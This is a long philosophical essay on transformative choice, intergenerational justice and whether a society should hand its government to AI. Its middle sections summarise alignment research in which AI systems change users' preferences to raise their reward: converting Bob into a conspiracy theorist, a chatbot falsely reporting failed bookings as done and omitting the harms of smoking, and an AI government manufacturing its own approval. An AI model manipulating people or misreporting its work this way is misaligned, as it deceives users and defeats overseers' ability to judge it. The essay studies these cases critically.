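Both of Nora's options are self-endorsing, because whichever one she chooses, she will rank it first by the values she then has. Baumann argues that in such cases there may be no reason to choose one option over the other. His example is Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child. She will be happy with whichever life she chooses and strongly prefer it to the other. Baumann assumes that she has no preference yet, or that her present preference doesn't matter because she is choosing for her future self.

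Simone has to judge her options by some set of preferences, and the two sets available to her conflict. She could try to follow the preferences of the future self who is more like her now, but Baumann thinks that choosing either future will make it seem the closer one.

She might instead ask which future self would be happier. Baumann gives several reasons why this question may have no answer. One self may be capable of greater happiness than the other. The same event might then bring the first halfway to her limit and the second almost all the way to hers, without showing that the second was happier. One may distinguish five grades of happiness and the other fifteen, with no correct way to match them up. They may also judge happiness by different standards of a good life. Many people would say that Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was often close to suicide, had an unhappy life, but he reportedly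 said at the end that it had been wonderful.

Baumann claims that neither of Simone's options is better and that they aren't equally good either. If they were equal, she could toss a coin. Learning more wouldn't help, because there is no fact for her to learn. Paul's argument about parenthood, by contrast, depends on what people can't know beforehand. Chang has suggested that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Baumann replies that this still wouldn't tell Simone what to do.

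He limits his conclusion to futures that are roughly equally good. He thinks that joining the French Foreign Legion would make him miserable, so he has a good reason not to join. But if he can tell that he would be miserable in one possible life and content in another, he must be able to compare the two on at least a rough scale. Bykvist points out that people make finer comparisons all the time, such as saying that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Nora may be unable to tell whether a 14 on one scale is better than a 10 on the other, but a bigger gap might be clear enough.

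Baumann's argument also fits Simone better than Nora. Simone has no view about children and wants only what will be best for her. Nora already has a view about who should govern, and it isn't only about her own future happiness. If an ideal she holds now can give her a reason to act, she has a reason to keep control even if her two futures can't be compared. Baumann's conclusion is strongest for people who choose only for the sake of their future selves.

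### Choosing only what every set of values ranks higher

Under a more cautious rule, unanimity, Nora should choose an option only if it ranks higher by every set of values she has or might come to have. The rule uses only the order of her preferences, so it requires no weights or common scale, and it doesn't matter whether the handover scores 14 or 7.

A rule that requires every set of values to agree often gives no answer. If two sets of values each ranked two options at random, they would agree half the time. Five sets would agree one time in 16, and ten sets one time in 512. Real values aren't random, and people with very different outlooks agree that famine is bad, so the rule can reject a handover that would leave everyone hungry and regretful. But when both options are self-endorsing, as Nora's are, the rule never gives an answer, because each option ranks first by the values it produces.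 It also fails for the social media user because, as Pettigrew notes, none of that person's plans is best by their preferences at every time.

Bykvist thinks the rule can be wrong about what is good for someone even when it gives an answer. In the example below, which uses his numbers, people prefer human control whether or not a handover happens.

| | Keeping control | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Values if control is kept | 0 | −2 |
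| Values after a handover | 8 | 6 |

The unanimity rule implies that keeping control is better. But people who kept control would be indifferent to their lives, while people living under AI would like theirs. If a life is good for someone only when they favour it while living it, the handover gives people good lives and keeping control doesn't. Keeping control then can't be better for them, which contradicts the unanimity rule. Bykvist concludes that we should give up the rule. His argument is strong as a claim about well-being but weaker as advice on how to vote, because people who would be happy under AI but would still rather govern themselves may have reasons unrelated to how well their lives are going.

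Bykvist also shows that a looser version of the rule can go round in circles. In the looser version, people compare two options using only the values that those two options would produce. Suppose there are three options, and each produces a different ranking:

| Option chosen | Ranking it produces, best first |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

People who chose A and people who chose B would both prefer A to B, so A is better than B. By the same method, B is better than C and C is better than A, so every option is worse than some other. The stricter version, which uses all three rankings for every comparison, avoids this circle only by ranking no option above another, since one of the three rankings always reverses the order given by the other two.

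When the unanimity rule gives no answer, Nora still has to vote. Taken literally, "choose only what every set of values ranks higher" forbids both of her options, but one of them will happen. She could decide that humans should stay in control unless every set of values favours a handover, or that the handover should go ahead unless every set opposes it. To prefer the first, she needs some further reason, such as that a society that keeps control can still hand it over later.

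## What an AI should do when it changes the preferences it serves

Nora had to decide which of her preferences should count. Anyone designing an AI system to serve her faces the same decision, because the system has to aim at satisfying either her preferences at forty or those at sixty. The designer also has a problem that Nora doesn't, because an AI that talks to her every day can satisfy her either by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants into something easier to provide.

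*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates this with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Then one day she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant is now in much the same position as the wife of Parfit's Russian, who had promised to ignore him if he changed his mind.

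In a second version of the story, the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy habits, and she really is satisfied in the end. The Alice who made the request might have been horrified and called this manipulation.

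### A model in which the person can change

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. The reward function never changes, so the model can't represent a person whose preferences change.

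Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set of "cognitive states" that the person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person would judge the AI's behaviour, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The AI's actions can now change the person as well as the world, and the same person can score the same action differently at different times. Sometimes no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, so the designer has to choose which reward functions count.

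In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self if the AI stops. He scores each round as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's values as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the total score over ten rounds, and Bob scores each round by the values he has when it begins. Doing nothing scores 10 per round, for a total of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every round scores −100 in the first round and 100 in each of the other nine, for a total of 800, so the AI converts him. By Bob's original values, those ten rounds would total −1,000. An AI that planned only two rounds ahead would leave him alone, because converting him would total 0 and doing nothing would total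 20. An AI that planned three rounds ahead would convert him, because that would total 100 and doing nothing would total 30.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of values and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the AI could ever get from the unchanged person, an AI that plans far enough ahead does best by changing them. Any unhappiness along the way happens only once, so the higher scores outweigh it if the future is long enough. A handover could easily fit this description, since it would last for generations and the first generation would probably need the most persuading.

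Making the AI short-sighted doesn't reliably help. It rules out slow kinds of influence but not quick ones, such as clickbait, which attracts users now but makes them trust the recommendations less later. An AI that looks only one step ahead keeps serving clickbait because it doesn't account for the lost trust, while one that looks further ahead stops.

### Eight possible aims

Designers can also change which values do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities.

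| Aim | Values that score the AI's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the AI for converting Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock people into old values |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Can still lead to unwanted influence, and gives up on improving those values |
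| Constrained real-time reward | Current values, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current values, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still change people unwantedly |
| ParetoUD | All of them: none may rank the AI's policy below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

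Six of the eight can permit influence that the person would object to. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are much stricter, but in cases like Bob's they forbid the AI from doing anything.

Under initial reward, an AI ignores people's later values but can still have reason to influence them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. Serving someone's first wishes can even turn them against those wishes. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The AI encourages him to become one, he comes to hate it, and the AI keeps him at it because that is what he originally wanted.

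ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) resembles the unanimity rule, with inaction as the default. The AI may influence people only if every set of values they have or could come to have ranks the result at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, it must not choose one if another ranks higher by some of those values and no lower by the rest. An AI that could bring about Nora's handover would have to leave her alone, because her present values favour keeping control.

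ParetoUD is harder to apply to an AI that already governs than to one that might take power. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define. If an AI runs the schools and writes the budget, doing nothing would close the schools and leave the country without a budget.

Carroll and colleagues also doubt that any formula could be right in every case. They imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more, even for times when she will be tired again. Her scores are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions change her in the same way. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, and a rule based only on the scores can't treat the two cases differently. Winning the Swiss over to women's suffrage and teaching children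 to love a dictator could also have the same scores.

A fuller description might distinguish the cases, for example by recording how each change came about. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but think it would be very hard to collect all the relevant information.

### Training an AI on approval

Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training methods already resemble some of these aims. Recommender systems that maximise clicks come close to maximising real-time reward. Chatbots trained on people's ratings come close to maximising final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

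Some of the same researchers later tested what such training could produce. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot to earn approval from simulated users. When its booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead and enjoyed it gave higher ratings afterwards.

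In another test, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. Extra safety training and filters on the training data helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

Another language model played the users, so these results don't show how often this happens to real people. Much of what the chatbot learned was ordinary deception, which doesn't require changing anyone's values. The smoking example is closer to Alice's case, because the chatbot changed what users did and then benefited from how they felt about it.

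Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes ranked the answer more likely to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions higher than the alternative.

Influence can also build on itself. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which AI systems learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the people they have influenced, which could entrench existing values. In the formal model of *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), the more a person uses an adviser, the more they rely on it, so the adviser can use its influence now to gain more later.

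### Why better information doesn't settle it

An AI could try to serve what people would want if they knew more. This might work for Alice if she is content only because she wrongly believes that fast food won't harm her. The AI would then correct that belief instead of soothing her.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider this a partial solution, and suggest that it could also cover what people would want if they thought harder. But they argue that it doesn't settle cases of genuine value change, in which someone's informed preferences change through drift, choice or transformation, and the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. Alice might know all the risks and have come to care more about enjoying her meals than about living longer. Giving the assistant more facts would not settle whether it should serve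 her earlier or later preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI assistants should instead meet standards for a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. Such an assistant would respect its users' autonomy and let their values develop without manipulation. This is useful for everyday assistants, because people already have some idea of what would be manipulative in a tutor or a secretary. But it relies on distinguishing acceptable influence from manipulation, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree is hard. An AI government would also shape the people who later renegotiated its standards.

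*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the difficulty to how researchers represent values. A preference ranking records what someone prefers but not why, so a society's rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change of taste. The paper calls for richer models that include people's reasons and can distinguish changes people would endorse on reflection from drift or manipulation. It describes this work as still mostly theoretical.

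Recording people's reasons for their preferences might distinguish Bob from Diana. It would be less reliable for people who grew up under an AI government, because the AI could have taught them their reasons along with their preferences.

### Approval as one condition among five

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, published online in July, accept that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and look for limits that still let an AI be useful. In their proposal, the AI pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being but may use only policies that meet five conditions:

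- **Inner coherence:** the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values don't conflict too much.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person, looking back at the end, is not too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences stay close enough to what they would have been under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI doesn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
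- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it favours keeping their options open.

Reflective endorsement is based on the preferences the person has at the end, so an AI could satisfy this condition by changing the person into someone who approves. The proposal's safety depends on whether the other four conditions would prevent this.

Epistemic integrity would stop the AI from winning approval by lying. But Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors, not to moral disagreement. The grandchildren who approve of AI government may have all their facts right and differ from their grandparents only in what they value.

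Requiring inner coherence could even encourage an AI to change a person more thoroughly. A citizen might enjoy the services of an AI government but still think of herself as belonging to a self-governing people. Kanwal and Tran would prefer to resolve such conflicts in favour of the deeper commitment. In their example, someone whose long working hours undermine the family they are meant to support might rethink the hours. But the formal condition measures only how much the layers disagree, so the AI could meet it by changing the citizen's identity to match her enjoyment.

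Empowerment under uncertainty would count against an irreversible handover while the AI was still unsure what people wanted. But this protection weakens as the AI becomes more certain, and an AI can become more certain by making people's preferences simpler and more settled.

That leaves bounded influence, which limits both the gap from the baseline at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. The town council's members valued control one point less after each step. If they would otherwise have kept valuing it at 5 points, a maximum gap of 2 would halt the process after the second step, where their original values would have stopped it. A maximum of 5 would allow all five steps.

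The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is a town that uses a rival AI, and whose residents lose interest in control equally fast, the gap is always zero and the limit never applies. The formula also compares average preferences, so an AI that was equally likely to make someone a fanatical supporter or opponent of AI rule might show no gap.

Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open the limits, the baseline and the measure of distance. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination, for example. A strict limit could have stopped an AI from persuading Swiss men in 1959 that women should vote. So their conditions can prevent an AI from producing its own approval only if someone sets a strict limit against a suitable baseline. The limit offers little protection if the AI has already changed the values of the person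 who sets it.

### The cost of tying an AI to the past

Designers could instead tie the AI to what people valued before it influenced them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, July 2026) models the possible drawbacks of this approach. Its default simulation follows 1,000 people with personal AI assistants over 10,000 steps. Each person's values are a point in a space with 60 dimensions, 40 for values shared across society and 20 for those of local communities. A second point, the environment, represents the values that would currently serve that person best. It drifts slowly and sometimes jumps, as it might when a new technology changes how people need to cooperate.

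People in the model learn from their environment, move towards their neighbours' values and vary a little at random. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user back towards it. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of this pull "alignment strength", but note that it could also be seen as a type of influence.

For one user in a steadily drifting environment, they derive how far the user's values end up lagging behind. Let *a* be the strength of the assistant's pull, *u* the rate at which the assistant updates its picture of the user, and *w* the rate at which the user learns from the environment. The lag, measured in steps of drift, is (*a* + *u*) / (*u* × *w*). With their default settings of *a* = 0.1, *u* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the user is 40 steps behind. The lag would be 20 steps without the pull and 120 with a pull of 0.5. An assistant with that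 stronger pull could bring the lag back to 40 by updating its picture five times as fast.

Users can't easily notice the problem. However strong the pull, the assistant's picture trails the user by 1/*u* steps, or 10 at the default setting. People in the model decide whether to use the assistant based on how well it matches their values, so at the default speed of drift they use it more than 99 per cent of the time whether they are 40 steps behind or 120. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. When they simulated a sudden and extreme change in the environment, people with a weak pull recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants.

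The lag can also slow society as a whole if institutions follow people's values. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from their environment, then by the paper's formula the environment changes at half the speed of the outside pressure for change when the assistants exert no pull, a third with the default pull, and a seventh with a pull of 0.5.

These drawbacks partly follow from the model's design, in which assistants can only pull people backwards and the direction the environment sets is always right. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that real changes can be harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an anchor to the past might then protect people. The simulated population also consists of the same people throughout, so the model doesn't cover children replacing their parents.

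The assumption about the environment matters most for a handover, because an AI government would control much of it. If the government made life easier for people who had stopped caring about self-government, then in the model the grandparents' attachment to self-government would count as lag and the grandchildren's approval as successful adaptation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's pull whenever a user has fallen far behind, but under such a government that would weaken one of the few things slowing the change.

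### When an AI government produces its own approval

Suppose two countries have AI governments. In one, parliament can overrule the AI, and in the other, the AI has abolished parliament. Each AI runs the schools and advises people throughout their lives, and 95 per cent of the people who grew up under each AI approve of how it governs. These approval rates don't show which government is better, because each AI has taught people to approve of the system they have, and an AI with enough influence over its citizens could win their approval whatever it did.

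The AI wouldn't need to plan this. If its developers trained it to earn approval, training would reinforce whatever behaviour earned approval, as happened with the simulated users. The citizens' approval could also be sincere and well informed, so checking for lies or threats might not reveal anything wrong.

An AI would need more influence to win people's approval for some actions than for others. Schooling is unlikely to make people approve of a famine, and the experiments on AI users found only limited changes in what people want. An AI with that little influence could still fail the test, because people could still disapprove of what it did. But after a handover, its influence could grow with each generation while people still relied on the same surveys.

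Holding the AI to the grandparents' values would prevent it from creating the standard by which it is judged, but might bind the grandchildren to their grandparents' mistakes. Limiting the AI's influence on values would leave people more room to change, but someone would have to estimate what the grandchildren would have valued without the AI. After two generations of AI government everywhere, there might be no country without it to use as a comparison.

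## From one person's choice to a society's

So far Nora, a single voter, has stood in for a whole society. A real handover would involve millions of people, and Ullmann-Margalit's account of opting doesn't cover it, because she excluded official decisions that mainly affect others, such as a judge sentencing a defendant to death.

A war can change a conscript as deeply as parenthood changes a parent. But the conscript hasn't opted, because he didn't choose to fight, and neither has the statesman who sent him, because he was acting in office. So the war falls outside Ullmann-Margalit's theory, even though someone knowingly took an irrevocable step that changed what many people believe and want. A handover that a parliament approved would also fall outside it.

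She doesn't discuss people who hold no office but still decide mainly for others, such as parents choosing for a baby or voters in a referendum. Some decisions are both personal and official. Edward VIII's abdication, one of her examples of opting, decided both his own future and who would be king.

In the encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience*, Chan considers what would follow if the theory applied to judges. Prison can transform people, so if nobody can rationally choose a transformation, no judge can rationally pass a long sentence. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues more modestly that a judge who imposes life without parole rules out using any later evidence of how the prisoner has changed. Permanently handing government to an AI would similarly stop people from acting on what they later learned about how it governs. This is a reason for caution even if nobody knows what prison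 or AI government would feel like.

### Whose experience, and whose values

Allen, a political scientist at the University of Bath, thinks whole electorates can face transformative choices. He borrows the philosopher Eric Schliesser's term "collective transformative experiences" and gives Brexit as an example. Britons had little idea what leaving the European Union would be like until they did it, and leaving changed how the country saw its place in the world.

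But a country has no experiences of its own, and Britons were affected differently. Some lost a right to live in France that mattered to them, some felt they had regained control, and others carried on much as before. So when a society chooses, it lacks what Paul's first premise requires, a single person whose experience could settle the matter.

It is also unclear what it means for a society's values to change. Suppose a town has 100 voters, of whom 60 oppose AI government and 40 favour it. Over twenty years the 30 oldest voters die, 24 of them opponents, and 30 young people replace them, 27 of them supporters. Support has risen from 40 to 61 (40 − 6 + 27), so the town has new core preferences, even though nobody has changed their mind or had a transformative experience.

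Nora has a selfish reason to care about her future preferences, because she will be the one living with them. The town's older voters may care about the young, but only as they care about other people. Paul's objection to treating future selves as other people doesn't apply here, because the young are other people. The older voters have to ask what would be fair to the young, which they can't work out from their own self-interest.

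Nora also had only one set of present values. A society's members disagree before the choice as well as after it, so even a decision to go by present values needs a rule for combining them. Under simple majority rule, 51 people out of 100 can permanently commit the other 49. Some of the 51 may never experience what they voted for. An eighty-year-old man who votes for a handover that starts in thirty years takes almost none of the risk himself, and he won't be there to explain his vote to the people who live with the result.

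### Choosing for a deaf child

Parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant are in a position much like the predecessors'. The implant stimulates the auditory nerve electrically, which helps profoundly deaf people perceive speech but doesn't give them ordinary hearing. It generally helps spoken language most if a child receives it before age three, so the parents have to decide before the child can. Howard (2015) points out in *Transforming Others* that nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, who find it hard to imagine the child's possible future perspectives.

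People disagree even about what would count as success. Medical researchers often look at how fluently the child speaks, while deaf advocates ask whether the child has good access to language of any kind, including sign. A child who grows up signing may come to value deaf culture and be glad that the parents refused the implant, but the same child, given an implant, may be glad that they agreed to it.

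Parents often justify a decision by saying "you'll be glad I did it". Howard tests this reasoning on an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Howard argues that the father should have considered both possible futures and left his son's legs alone. The son would have had good reason to be glad if his legs had not been broken, while his gladness that they were might just have been his way of coping with having so few other options.

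For the deaf child, the same comparison ends in a tie, because the parents can expect reasonable gladness either way. Howard thinks they then have to decide on other grounds, which might include the child's welfare and the effect on the deaf community. She doesn't conclude from the tie that either choice would be right.

The predecessors face the same tie. Like the parents, they influence the outcome even if they do nothing, since children who grow up governing themselves also get their values from their upbringing. But the parents can talk to deaf adults with and without implants, while the predecessors can't talk to anyone who has lived after a handover. The parents' child can also later meet people who grew up differently, because hearing people, signers and implant users will still live in the same country whatever one family decides. After a national handover, there might be no people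 who grew up differently for the children to meet.

The parents are also under more time pressure. If they wait until the child is old enough to be consulted, the best years for learning speech will have passed. A society that puts off a handover loses whatever the AI would have done better in the meantime, which could be a lot, but it can usually still hand over later.

### People who owe their existence to the choice

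The parents of a deaf baby are choosing for a child who already exists, but most successors don't exist yet, and which people come to exist may depend on the choice. Derek Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem. In Chan's version, a prospective parent can have a child from either of two embryos and picks the one with a genetic defect that causes monthly migraines. This seems wrong. But if the child is glad to be alive, she can hardly say the choice made her worse off, because she would never have existed otherwise.

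A handover would affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, there might be nobody alive who would also have existed without it. Suppose the lives of people under AI government go well enough to score 60, and the different people who would have lived under self-government would have scored 80. Nobody in the first group is 20 points worse off than they would otherwise have been. For the same reason, if the scores were reversed, supporters of the handover couldn't say that it had made these later people better off.

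Chan suggests that the puzzle may extend to cochlear implants, because growing up hearing produces a radically different person from growing up deaf. On this view, an adult who wished their parents had chosen differently would in effect be wishing that they didn't exist. This seems less convincing, because the baby already existed when the parents decided, and the adult can point to a photograph of that baby and say "that was me". Anyone already alive at the time of a handover, including a small child, could likewise complain that it had made them worse off.

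One reply to the non-identity problem is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular, so replacing a life that scores 80 with one that scores 60 is bad even if nobody has a complaint. This reply works well for the migraines, because both possible children would rather not have them. A handover is harder for it to handle because the two groups wouldn't agree on the scores. People who grew up under AI government might score their own lives at 80 and lives under self-government at 60.

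People can also complain about how others treat them even if they owe their existence to that treatment. Someone born into slavery may exist only because slave traders brought her parents to the same plantation, but slavery still wrongs her. So the non-identity problem removes only one kind of complaint, and successors could still object that their predecessors had denied them something every generation should have.

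### What one generation must leave the next

Zwarthoed (2015), in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, considers what that something might be. If justice requires only that later people can satisfy their preferences, one generation could teach the next to be happy with very little and then use up most of the world's resources. Zwarthoed accepts teaching frugal tastes, because adults can't raise children without influencing what they want, and children who get no lessons in frugality will learn from advertising to want expensive things. But she thinks children should also learn to question the tastes they have been given, partly because people who can revise their preferences cope better in a fast-changing world.

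Once they can do this, some of them will change their minds, so the older generation has to leave them enough resources to act on the change. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a frugal life takes 4 units of resources and an expensive one takes 10. If a fifth of them come to want the expensive life, the average need is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 units, so leaving 4 units each, which would be enough if everyone stayed frugal, is too little.

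A similar rule for a handover would let predecessors raise children to like AI government, as long as the children also learned to criticise it and could replace it if they changed their minds. To replace it, the children would need people who still knew how to write a budget, and an elected body with the power to dismiss the AI. A handover that nobody could reverse would break the rule even if every successor approved of it. Keeping human control would usually satisfy the rule, because successors who came to prefer AI government could still introduce it.

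### Imposing the change on people who object

Adults who vote against a handover have a more direct complaint. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, asks when people may interfere with someone else's transformative choice. In one example, Jill has won a scholarship to a distant university, and her childhood sweetheart Jack is thinking of trying to stop her. Akhlaghi argues that Jack can't justify this by claiming to know what would be best for her. Neither of them knows what university will be like for her, and it isn't clear whether her present or future interests should count.

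Akhlaghi concludes that people have a right to decide for themselves whether to discover who they will become, and that others have a duty not to interfere. The duty rules out force and manipulation, and sometimes argument, for instance when someone talks as though they knew what university would be like for the person deciding. The duty is stronger when a choice is more likely to change a person's core preferences. But other considerations can outweigh it, so people may stop someone who wants to go on a killing spree to find out who they would become.

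This right protects only a person's choices about their own life. Supporters of a handover might appeal to it, arguing that their opponents are stopping them from finding out who they would become under AI government, but a national handover would also change everyone else's life. A supporter who lets an AI manage her own affairs has a much better claim to be left alone.

Akhlaghi's duty doesn't clearly forbid the handover either, because he discusses only changes that people choose for themselves. But he grounds the duty in people having some authorship over who they are, and this reason seems to count at least as much against changing people who have refused. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, uses this reason to defend a right *not* to have transformative experiences. He imagines a seventeen-year-old who has enough credits to skip his last year of school. His parents would wrong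 him by forcing him to start university early, even if he would end up happier.

Silver thinks people can forfeit this right if their present way of life violates the rights of others, as a bully's does. This helps to explain why Swiss men who had voted against women's suffrage had no right to stop it when it came in 1971, however much it changed them. Most opponents of a handover aren't in that position. They want to keep governing themselves with their fellow citizens, including those who disagree with them. Supporters could reply that human governments start wars and neglect the poor, but they would have to show that the AI would do much better and that no less drastic remedy would work.

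Silver's right rests on the decisions by which people have already made themselves who they are, and he accepts that it may not cover those who have only just become capable of such decisions. So it would protect the grandparents, but not the small children whose values a handover would shape most. Children would need a different protection, such as Zwarthoed's requirement that they be able to change their minds and act on their new views.

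The right can't be a veto either. Suppose each resident of a town is 99.9 per cent likely to agree to a plan, independently of the others. In a town of 1,000, the chance that everyone agrees is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. In a town of 10,000, it is less than one in 20,000. If every objector could block any public decision that might change them, such as building a school, a large society could make very few of those decisions.

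Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, doubt that Akhlaghi has found a new right. They argue that the right can't hold for many transformative choices and would cover many choices unlikely to transform anyone. They still agree with him that people are justified in interfering much less often than they tend to think. That is enough to give dissenters a serious objection to a handover. The objection is stronger the more the handover would change them and the harder it would be to leave.

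### Institutions that train their own leaders

Disagreement may also shrink because institutions shape the people who later run them. Chan describes how the philosopher Jennifer Morton applies this argument to elite universities. Students may arrive with no wish to protect the privileges of the elite, but by graduation they belong to it and have an interest in defending it. Many go on to influence social policy, and so help decide which opportunities the next generation will have.

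A tiny number of such universities have educated a large share of the most influential Americans, including presidents, senators and Nobel Prize winners, according to a study by Jonathan Wai and colleagues reported in Education Next (2025). This finding shows where leaders studied but not whether studying there changed them. Students who already shared the elite's outlook may have been more likely to apply.

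The process Morton describes could begin well before a handover. If future officials learned their work from AI advisers, they might, without anyone planning it, come to see decisions made without AI as irresponsible, and then write the rules on how much to delegate. Politicians already change in office, and Allen suggests that their views on policy may shift even while they are trying to get elected.

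The comparison is less exact after a handover. Elite graduates go on to hold power, whereas students at AI-run schools would learn to live under a government they didn't run. Elite universities also have rivals and critics who studied elsewhere and can push for reform. If one AI ran every school, everyone who later sat on a committee to review its powers would have learned from it what good government looks like.

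### What a public choice can rest on

Comparing people is harder than comparing one person's past and future selves. Nora had to put two sets of her own values on a common scale, and a society has to do this for millions of people, many of them not yet born. Zwarthoed suggests building on the economist John Harsanyi's idea that people could compare their welfare by imagining having each other's preferences. People can't reliably imagine the preferences of distant descendants, but parents can make the comparison with their children, and those children can later make it with their own. Each pair of generations would agree on a scale, and the scales would form a chain.

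Small errors could build up along the chain. If each generation overestimated the next one's welfare by 10 per cent, the estimate after ten generations would be about 2.6 times the true figure (1.1^10). Zwarthoed accepts that the standard would shift as preferences changed. A handover could make the errors larger if it changed children so much that their parents could not imagine wanting the same things.

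Evidence, though, is often easier to use for a society than for one person. The couple deciding whether to have a child didn't know which group of parents they belonged to, but a government planning childcare for 1,000 couples doesn't need to know this about each couple. If half come from a group in which 70 per cent are glad to be parents and half from one in which 30 per cent are, it can expect about 350 + 150 = 500 couples to be glad. As Chan notes, social trends can be predictable even when individuals aren't. For a handover, trials in several towns could provide such figures.

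Paul's worry that relying on statistics is inauthentic also matters less. A health minister would be doing her job badly if she ignored statistics and relied on what she imagined an illness would feel like. The same applies to citizens voting on how other people will live.

A public choice can also rest on justice. Swiss women were entitled to vote because they were citizens like the men, and people could establish that without knowing how voting would feel. Without comparing anyone's happiness, similar arguments could rule out a handover that a small group imposed on everyone else, or one that successors couldn't reverse. Whether living people can owe duties of justice to those not yet born is a central question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, but even someone who denied such duties would have to be fair to dissenters who are alive now.

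Justice is less help in judging a handover that nearly everyone accepts and that successors could undo. Some predecessors would still call it unjust, because they think people are entitled to govern themselves even if they would rather not. Their grandchildren might think justice requires giving everyone the most competent government available, since a handover can change people's ideas of justice along with their other values.

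## What the verdicts of predecessors and successors are worth

If a society can't settle a handover by appealing to justice, it can still consider people's opinions. In the original example, most of the predecessors reject AI government, but their grandchildren would approve of it. Such verdicts can be evidence of whether the handover is good or bad, or they can be part of what makes it good or bad, as guests' enjoyment is part of what makes a party a success.

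If a "good" handover simply meant one that successors approve of, their approval would prove it good by definition, and nobody would learn anything from it. So anyone who uses approval as evidence needs a standard that doesn't depend on the verdict of either predecessors or successors. Some philosophers believe in values that hold whatever people want, which would provide one. More modestly, the two groups may share some standards. Both would presumably object to an AI government that caused a famine or jailed innocent people, and their verdicts can be evidence of how well it avoids such failures. Their verdicts can't be evidence in the same way about whether self-government matters for its own sake, because the two groups disagree about that.

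Treating approval as part of what makes a handover good avoids the need for a separate standard, but it doesn't change how the two futures in the example compare. Both are self-endorsing, so the grandchildren would be content with their government either way. If that contentment is worth 10 points, each future gets 10 points. To get a different result, supporters of the handover would have to say why approval from people who grew up under AI counts for more than approval from people who grew up governing themselves, or more than the grandparents' rejection. That is Nora's question about whose preferences should decide, and counting approval doesn't settle it.

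### Being glad afterwards

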